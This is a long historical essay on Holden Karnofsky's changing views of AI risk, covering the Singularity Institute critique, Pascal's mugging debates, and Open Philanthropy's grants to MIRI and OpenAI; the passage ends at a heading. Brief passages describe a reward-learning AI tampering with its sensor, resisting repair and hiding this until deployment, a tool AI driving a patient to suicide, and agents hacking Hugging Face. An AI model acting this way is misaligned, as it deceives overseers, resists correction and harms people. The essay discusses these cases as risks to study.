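In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (June 2010), Karnofsky called the risks and potential benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject. He also said the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He had read two blogs and spoken to the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and he planned to learn more.

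In the comments, Paul Crowley asked whether even a small reduction in extinction risk would do more good than the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed that it would, but he had not heard of any project whose expected effect on human survival was clearly better than that of ordinary good works, which leave the world richer and more capable. He was also bothered that the arguments for such projects would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people doing the work. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent extinction ended up causing it.

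Karnofsky visited the institute in February 2011 and spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows programme. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, several colleagues were trying to publish academic papers, and Vassar wanted to assemble experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. The institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether more money would let it do more, he was told that it had no immediate plans for more funding, although a team to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

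Karnofsky took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking for new donors, and that the remaining question was whether its existing donors should continue. He accepted that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a friendly one first would be astronomically beneficial, but he had doubts about the team and its approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, or commercial products in harmless areas like speech recognition. The institute's staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building advanced AI might be dangerous, which gave them a reason to withhold some of the evidence that would have impressed him.

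The interview later caused a quarrel on LessWrong. A defender of the institute complained that Murray knew nothing about its funding needs and compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had corrected the notes before GiveWell published them. In January 2012 he added that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

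The same defender claimed that GiveWell's method would have led it to argue against eradicating smallpox, and credited the point to Carl Shulman. Shulman replied that he had been misunderstood. He had criticised the bell curve in Karnofsky's examples, but had not said that GiveWell would use such a curve to reject a real programme. Karnofsky said that he wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims and did not dismiss them outright. The case for eradicating smallpox could have met that standard, because vaccination had already eliminated the disease from Europe and North America when the World Health Organization began its global campaign in 1959. A charity trying to prevent something that has never happened cannot have a record like that, so Karnofsky looked for other signs that the institute's staff were unusually capable.

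### Would Friendly AI be safe?

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. GiveWell had by then started GiveWell Labs, the wider search for giving opportunities that later became Open Philanthropy, so the institute now fell within its scope. Dario Amodei, Cari Tuna and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

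Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a machine of enormous intelligence, with what looked like an airtight proof that its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He thought that switching the machine on would still end in disaster more than 90% of the time. Cryptographers have decades of practice at proving systems secure, and their proofs still turn out to be wrong. The programmers might have chosen the wrong goals, or the machine might misunderstand the world. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error would probably be fatal, and nobody could run an experiment first.

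He also thought that any theory written in 2012 would probably have little to do with AI as people eventually built it. In a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute, he had likened some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet existed (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. If both of his figures are right, the chance that the theory matters and a machine built on it turns out well is below 1%. But "below 1%" could mean one in 200 or one in a trillion, and a donor would treat those very differently.

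Karnofsky's most debated objection was about the difference between "tools" and "agents". A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky argued that programmers could build even a very advanced AI to stop after explaining its calculation. He argued that such a tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people work out how to make a safe agent, so the institute's theory would be unnecessary. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would raise the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build agents.

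In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that much software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. An advanced tool might also give advice that nobody could check, such as a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer. Limiting it to advice people can understand creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool outputs a message that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that making a tool safe would take almost the same specialists as making an agent safe.

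Muehlhauser added that if six teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had expected this argument. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Karnofsky was wrong to expect developers to stop at tools, since AI companies later built agents, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, but this does not mean the institute's theory would have made those agents safer.

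Karnofsky gave less weight to the familiar doubts that advanced AI might be far off, less powerful than the institute expected, or more inclined to bargain with people than to attack them. If these had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong enough to justify funding.

### Judging the people instead of the programme

A charity that distributes bed nets repeats something that has worked elsewhere, but the institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to whether its staff seemed able to do it. They had published a great deal without clearly answering his main objections, and they had few impressive endorsements and no measurable goals. They also seemed to believe themselves unusually rational. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, but said that writing them didn't show he was skilled at being rational, just as writing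 good essays about basketball wouldn't show that someone could play. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on activities other than AI research. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of its budget for the year.

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. After reading the draft, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either right, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he wrote that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. It had concentrated on attracting supporters because a research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. In the comments, he said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books. Yudkowsky said the board had reported the theft even though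 it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. Another commenter reported knowing of a charity that had lost more and told nobody. The theft was still a failure of internal controls, but the institute is hard to compare with other charities if many of them hide their losses.

Readers differed over how much the critique added. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong discussion of the complaints about the organisation, one reader thought Karnofsky had mostly summarised doubts already common on the site. Another, who had often heard there that the institute was a good place to donate, found the critique very persuasive.

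Muehlhauser mainly argued in the institute's defence that it and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were the two organisations working most directly on AI risk, and that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it. Karnofsky replied that he was comparing it with every charity seeking donations, whatever its cause. He also thought that the broader a charity's mission, the more impressive its team had to be, because donors would have fewer specific results to check. Donors who had already decided to fund work on AI risk could reasonably give to the best group available, but GiveWell had made no such decision.

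### Magic powers and very large numbers

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that its weaknesses hardly mattered, because with so much at stake even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging. His 2011 model discounts larger claims more heavily, but the original Pascal's mugging problem was designed to be harder to solve than that.

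Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

A common rule for setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (a 0 or 1) needed to describe it. The stranger's story takes many bits because a full description would have to cover another universe and its laws. At 332 bits, its probability would be about 1 in 10^100, low enough to cancel out a threat to 10^100 people. But a few more symbols can describe a number of people too large for 332 bits, or even 332 million, to offset. As Yudkowsky later explained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), this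 makes it impossible to calculate an expected value. When each hypothesis's probability is multiplied by what is at stake, the results keep growing, so their sum never settles. In 2007, Yudkowsky worried that an AI reasoning this way would base everything it did on absurd possibilities.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the problem as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal now thinks he is much less likely to pay, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can provide any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth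 one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal expects to gain 100 days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real difficulty, because a sensible person could give the mugger's claim a probability below 1 in 10^18. A probability that low justifies Pascal in keeping his wallet, but it does not help against larger promises.

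### What it costs to refuse

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why no way of weighing tiny chances of enormous benefits is comfortable. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems a good trade. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and will almost certainly die at once.

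Someone who approves of every trade and of the result is, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, reckless. Someone who stops somewhere is timid, since they turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means denying that a chain of improvements must end with something better than it started with. In everyday life people avoid both extremes. Tomi Francis, in a *Summary* of the paper, points out that it would be too timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of the traffic on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark towards a party celebrating tomorrow's lottery win.

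*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero. If Pascal ignored anything less likely than one in a quadrillion, he would refuse the mugger and keep his wallet. But with any such threshold, a chance just above it can justify a huge sacrifice while a chance just below it counts for nothing. Some gambles also have only unlikely outcomes. If a lottery has ten billion different prizes and every ticket wins one of them, someone who ignores chances of one in ten billion would have to ignore every prize. Pruss (2022) suggests trimming only the extremes. If there is only a tiny chance of an outcome at least as good as a given one, or at least as bad, that outcome is valued as if it were at the cut-off. The ordinary prizes keep their value. Small chances also add up, so a person who takes a one-in-a-million risk a million times has a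 63% chance of suffering the harm at least once. Pruss thinks trimming may handle this too, though the right cut-off remains unknown.

Another response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. Suppose the value of saving n billion people is n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. The mugger then soon gains almost nothing by promising more. But saving a second billion people is worth only a third as much as saving the first, and someone with these values would rather save 100 billion people for certain than take a 99% chance of saving any larger number. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) objects that a ceiling requires people to change their values even in finite cases. The paper instead uses a number system in which infinite values can be multiplied and compared, so that doubling the chance of an infinite reward doubles its expected value. Gambles that previously all had the same infinite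 value can then be ranked. Long shots can still win, because any positive real probability of a higher order of infinity beats a lower one.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability of claims that one person has enormous influence. Among N people, only a few can each hold the fate of all the others, so the chance of being one of them is roughly 1/N. Multiplying that chance by the N people at stake gives about the same expected number of people affected, however large N is. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, but the victim still refuses to believe that five dollars could save 10^(10^100) people, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome such a low prior. A physicist reasoning the same way would have to reject a well-tested theory if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants. *What is so wrong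 with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* still considers the most promising reason to refuse to be near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but admits that some long shots would remain attractive.

Hanson's penalty is much less of a problem for AI risk than for the mugger's offer. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe could support around 10^80 centuries of life, and that the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far are responsible for whether it does. The penalty makes the prior probability of being one of those people about 1 in 10^68. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, far less than the roughly one million bits that human eyes send the brain each second. A donor could therefore accept the penalty, refuse the mugger and still believe that people today can affect an enormous future.

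The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson prefers to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be better than any certain good. He argues that people who reject it can be forced into odd positions. Their choice between two gambles may depend on how well people lived in ancient India, although neither gamble affects those people. They might know that any discovery about ancient India would lead them to choose the long shot, yet have to refuse it until they had done the research. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a narrower version supports fanaticism. A fanatic, however, would have to let a child drown for a tiny chance of a large enough benefit elsewhere.

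Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to keep ordinary expected value by pointing out that the mugger's offer is only one of many possibilities. There might also be a tiny chance that keeping the wallet leads to an enormous reward. If these possibilities balance, the mugger's offer no longer affects the decision. This works only when a donor has no more reason to believe in one possibility than in the others. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) similarly argues that before acting on a warning about an unlikely catastrophe, people need defensible limits on its probability and impact, and need to look for other possibilities that would matter at least as much.

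### Is a donation to AI safety a mugging?

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe could be 10% even if the chance that one donation prevents it is 1 in 100 million. Many ordinary decisions involve similarly small chances of making a difference. Beckstead pointed out in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post that a voter in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Spending a few minutes to vote is still reasonable if the result would significantly affect ten million people.

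A donation to medical research can also have a tiny chance of making the difference. Suppose a vaccine project costs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of saving a million lives. A donor who gives $500 pays for a millionth of it. If every dollar contributes equally, the donation has about a 1 in 5 million chance of making the difference, and it saves 0.2 lives on average, or one for every $2,500. Most people would not call this a case of Pascal's mugging.

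Beckstead thought that a lifetime of effective donations might reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives in expectation. Bed nets funded by GiveWell's 2026 grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would save seven lives for about $29,000, which many people could give over a lifetime. Even if Beckstead's figure is right and donating to reduce extinction risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, it beats bed nets only if the donor gives less than $29,000 in total or also counts future generations.

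Beckstead acknowledged that voters can expect millions of others to take part, while few people were working to prevent extinction. People can also use past elections and polls to estimate how close a race will be, and earlier vaccine projects to estimate how often such research succeeds, but in 2010 they had no similar evidence for the institute's work.

Karnofsky told Beckstead that he would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. By a mugging, he meant being expected to give money on the basis of a story with no serious evidence behind it, merely because he could not name a probability low enough to dismiss it. Beckstead replied that people can be confident that a chance is above some level without knowing what it is. For example, he could not say how likely copper prices were to do very well over 30 years, but would put the chance at one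 in 1,000 or more. Karnofsky could not set even a minimum for the institute's chance of success. He added that someone who felt sure it was better than 0.01% should reach a different conclusion, so a donation that was a mugging for him could be a reasonable bet for another donor.

People have since applied the label to cases that do not fit it. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky regretted inventing the term because people had begun to use it for any charity with high stakes, whether or not its chances were low. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) instead criticizes the use of the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. But an argument can have realistic-sounding high stakes and still be flawed. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger has no magic and wants a free pint of beer. He appeals only to plausible facts about humanity's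 long future and the minute chance that buying him a drink could change it. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that a person who ignores tiny probabilities, and so can refuse muggers, may still have reason to prioritize the far future.

The institute's leading figures did not want donors to rely on tiny probabilities. When Karnofsky raised such an argument in the 2011 interview, the staff said other people might use it on their behalf but they did not. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that they thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny. Yudkowsky argued that people living before the arrival of advanced AI should expect to find reasonable chances to influence the future, and so had no need to bet on remote ones. He also warned against assuming that a claim is improbable because its consequences are large. Global warming, for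 example, has enormous consequences, but physics gives reason to expect that carbon dioxide will trap heat.

Pointing to the stakes was a weaker answer to Karnofsky's doubts about whether the institute would help or harm. If a donation is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it, its expected value is zero however many lives depend on the result. If it is slightly more likely to cause extinction, larger stakes make the donation worse. Even a donor who accepted fanaticism would first have had to decide whether Karnofsky was right that encouraging people to build Friendly agents was dangerous.

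### No recommendation

GiveWell did not recommend the institute. Karnofsky argued that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it, although he thought the institute should have some funding. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause and planned to investigate it through GiveWell Labs. Donors who already wanted to support that cause could put their money in a fund reserved for it and wait for better organisations. Muehlhauser objected that withholding money would hold back the improvements Karnofsky wanted, since even an audit cost money.

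Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of replies if the institute officially approved them. Muehlhauser approved three, including his own and Yudkowsky's, totaling 13,940 words. Karnofsky did not change his recommendation. He said he might still change his mind if the institute answered his objections clearly, changed its position, or gained more impressive achievements or endorsements. A public statement from Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil supporting the institute's specific arguments would have swayed him somewhat. He did not ask for an estimate of how many lives a donation would save.

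## Open Philanthropy's move into AI work, 2014 to 2021

In May 2016, four years after advising donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He explained his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. Within a year of the announcement, Open Philanthropy had given money to the same institute, now called MIRI, and Karnofsky was joining the board of OpenAI, a young non-profit that was trying to build advanced AI itself.

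### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky had known the case for worrying about AI since 2007. For some years he thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was about Pascal's mugging. He later decided that what had mattered more was his assumption that any topic this important would have a community of experts with credentials. He had reasoned that if computer scientists ignored MIRI, they probably had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to publish. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at those arguments.

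Over the next three years, Karnofsky found that this guess was wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's subject, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, but seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same arguments as MIRI but more carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". None of the researchers who criticised the book used Karnofsky's argument about tools. Friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that no academic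 field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

This removed a reason to doubt the danger but added no evidence for it. If most researchers had never considered the question, their silence was not evidence either way. The technical evidence was more directly relevant. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose workings people could hardly understand, so the transparent adviser that Karnofsky had imagined in 2012 looked less feasible.

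Other influences on Karnofsky had nothing to do with AI. He used to believe that projects rarely succeed without regular feedback. Then he studied 100 claimed successes of past philanthropy and found that many foundations had achieved roughly what they set out to do with little feedback. He was also impressed by Jeremy Bentham, who argued from simple premises for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Bentham is weak evidence for this kind of reasoning, since the radicals people still read are mostly the ones whose views were later accepted. But Karnofsky said he had looked for famous thinkers who were badly wrong and found fewer than he expected. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and said his changing social circle was a real but minor factor.

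Karnofsky still held to the 2011 argument. He thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw, and he thought people with little time to investigate could reasonably choose GiveWell's top charities, even if they cared about future generations. He changed mainly in thinking that AI risk now passed his test. The leading people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had offered positive reasons for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, and years of looking had not revealed a hidden flaw. In the terms of the 2011 formula, the estimate's error had shrunk. He also loosened the test. He would now need less evidence before deciding that experts had simply not engaged with an idea, and he would spend more time on ideas that sounded "wacky".

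### One long chain or many short arguments

Karnofsky had already restated the test without the formula in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which contrasts two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, asks what each one favours, and limits how much any unreliable perspective can count. If a shaky argument concludes that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if the figure were 10. In the 2011 model, by contrast, a larger claim could count for less than a smaller one.

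Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does basic research towards space colonisation. To be careful, the sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice and cuts the estimate for space by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and one part in 8,000 of the second. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might one day live on other planets. The cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one weak point in favour of space, and chooses the vaccine charity because it is better run, experts prefer it and charities of its type have a better record.

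The AI case works in much the same way. The calculation starts with a 10% chance that AI transforms the world within 20 years, the minimum Karnofsky later gave. The remaining figures are invented. If such an AI has a 5% chance of killing seven billion people, and a $10 million programme has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing this where it would otherwise happen, the programme saves an expected 3,500 lives. That is about $2,900 per life, somewhat less than the $4,100 for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. After the same 8,000-fold cut, the cost per life rises to $23 million. If the donor also counts a million future people for each person alive today, it falls to $23. The choice between nets and AI then depends almost entirely on how many future people the donor counts.

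Cluster thinking makes better sense of what Karnofsky did. The stakes were as high in 2012 as in 2016, and what changed was the other perspectives:

| Perspective | Karnofsky's view in 2012 | His view in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the possible benefit | Enormous, but the argument is thin | Enormous, and the argument has survived more scrutiny |
| Experts | They probably have strong objections | Hardly any have studied the question |
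| People doing the work | Few achievements, poorly organised | Better organised, and early to see a serious problem |
| Projects of this kind | They rarely succeed without feedback | Some do succeed |

In the comments, Robert Wiblin pointed out that capping the weights can make a cluster thinker ignore a huge increase in the stakes. If a space charity already had top marks for potential impact, discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought would not change the cluster thinker's choice. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them where the most is at stake. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged. Beckstead gave a more ordinary example, in which several solid arguments about rudeness and company policy should not outweigh one uncertain argument that an action might cause a nuclear meltdown.

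Helen Toner, who later worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, asked how to tell cluster thinking from rationalisation, since in both a person who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other. Carl Shulman had a simpler explanation for the enormous ratios. He thought people counted future generations for one cause and left them out for another. Saving a child from malaria also affects people not yet born, so a comparison that counts them only for AI is lopsided.

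Karnofsky wanted to use sequence thinking to find ideas and cluster thinking to choose among them. He also thought a large funder should support several causes at once, even if they rested on contradictory assumptions.

### Expecting most grants to fail

In April 2016 Karnofsky described what he called hits-based giving on Open Philanthropy's blog. A funder who cares about expected value should be as willing to make a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as one that is certain to prevent 500, and Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy was mostly risky. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which is commonly credited with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale could make up for a great many failures.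 Karnofsky also thought philanthropists were better placed than governments or companies to take such risks, because they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience.

Much of the advice that followed reversed GiveWell's practice. Staff should not require strong evidence, seek a high probability of success, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. They should accept some risk of living in an intellectual bubble. In Open Philanthropy's recorded talk *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (2017), Karnofsky said the approach was in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy. The approach is also in tension with cluster thinking. In 2014 he had valued expert opinion because it often predicts which way the arguments one hasn't thought of will point, and that reason applies equally when a funder hopes for a hit.

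The main danger of hits-based giving is that it can excuse any failure. If each grant has a 10% chance of a large success, ten grants in a row will all fail 35% of the time. A critic would need to see 29 straight failures before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, or 299 if the funder claims only a 1% chance per grant. Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study that would count the successes in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), but a study can only count successes that someone can recognise. Katharine McCormick's funding of the pill would qualify because she could see women taking it, but nobody can point to an AI catastrophe that a grant prevented.

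Karnofsky knew that the approach could look arrogant and might sometimes be so. He wanted staff to state their doubts, study the best objections, and never deceive or coerce people for the sake of a large goal. He also advised asking how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. These rules are sensible for choosing a grant, but a funder could follow them all for decades without finding a hit.

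### Making AI a priority

The AI programme was the biggest bet of this kind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". He meant that further study might well bring his estimate below 10% but was much less likely to bring it below 1%. He also thought transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away.

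Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on balance, but he worried about people misusing it and about accidents in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions. He gave no figure for that likelihood or for how much a grant could reduce it. The 10% estimate therefore supported the claim that AI was important, but it was not enough to calculate a cost per life saved.

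His biggest doubt had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early, when future AI might look nothing like current systems. A 20-year horizon weakened that doubt, and researchers had also described problems they could start on at once. One involved systems that learn from rewards, as a program learning to play Atari games does from its score. A much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it can get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then resist anyone who tries to repair the sensor. Such a system could pass every test before release, because it might discover this only once it had enough access to the world.

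Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans, seeking out likely critics, and talked to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected. But most of the 25 had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the interviews were mild encouragement at best. Karnofsky's reservations included the danger of an echo chamber. He also feared that drawing attention to AI risk could lead to exaggerated press coverage and then premature regulation, which could turn researchers against safety work. The commitment was mainly of senior staff time, which he said was scarcer than money.

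### Two verdicts on MIRI

MIRI was an obvious candidate for a grant, since it worked only on AI risk and could use more money. Its research was highly theoretical. For example, it studied how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. MIRI picked five of its best recent results, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, to assess the work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

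The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 for one year. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI 2016). MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction came true, but because MIRI expected the same reaction in either case, this didn't help show whether the research was good.

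One published reservation, on which the advisers strongly agreed, was that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Karnofsky had treated AI as urgent because it might arrive early, so this reservation is hard to square with the case for funding AI work. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. It gave the money partly because it distrusted its own verdict. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had also been writing about alignment in depth since 2001, when few others were, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

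In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times the earlier amount per year. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed one of the five results very positively. This one review mattered because Open Philanthropy had previously been unable to find anyone of that standing who was excited by MIRI's research, a lack Karnofsky had also noted in 2012. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. In February 2019 it recommended another $2.65 million over two years, bringing the total to about $6.9 million.

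### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed general support and a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for analysis of the policy problems AI might bring.

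OpenAI worked mostly on AI capabilities at the time. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but it said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. Being close to the decision-makers also seemed better than funding any one line of research, since nobody could plan reliably for events ten years away. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be safer, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

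Amodei and Christiano were now researchers at OpenAI as well as advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Karnofsky had argued the year before that excluding friends would mean losing some of the advice he valued most. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's personal relationships with grantees, so outsiders could no longer take them into account when judging a grant.

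Critics object that the grant paid OpenAI to develop AI faster. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total. An extra $10 million a year was a lot for an organisation of that size. One critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, an organisation that can afford 100 experiments has a 63% chance of at least one breakthrough. Another $30 million raises that chance to 73%.

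Defenders of the grant argue that OpenAI already existed and could have found the money elsewhere. Its first backers had spoken of giving up to $1 billion, and another $30 million would make almost no difference on top of that. Without the grant, OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner and created its profit-making arm before 2019. One defender even hoped that the grant had slowed things down. Critics reply that a board seat is a lot to give for money that was easy to get, and defenders answer that young organisations routinely offer seats to major backers.

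This defence addresses the money better than the board seat, which was the purpose of the grant. Defenders say Karnofsky made room for safety concerns at board meetings, and some have heard of improvements that outsiders cannot check because of confidentiality agreements. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor. He supported Toner as his replacement. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Toner left the board, and Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

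The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, they attached oversight conditions and acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The non-profit is now a foundation with about $130 billion. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission.

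As of 2026, the grant seems to have failed to secure lasting influence over OpenAI's governance. It is harder to tell whether it did harm. If the board seat lowered the chance of a catastrophe by two in a million and faster AI development raised it by one in a million, the grant was very good value. If those figures were reversed, it was worse than wasting the money. No available evidence shows which case is closer to the truth. By contrast, a disappointing bed net campaign has usually wasted some money but still protected some children.

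### Forecasts that others could criticise

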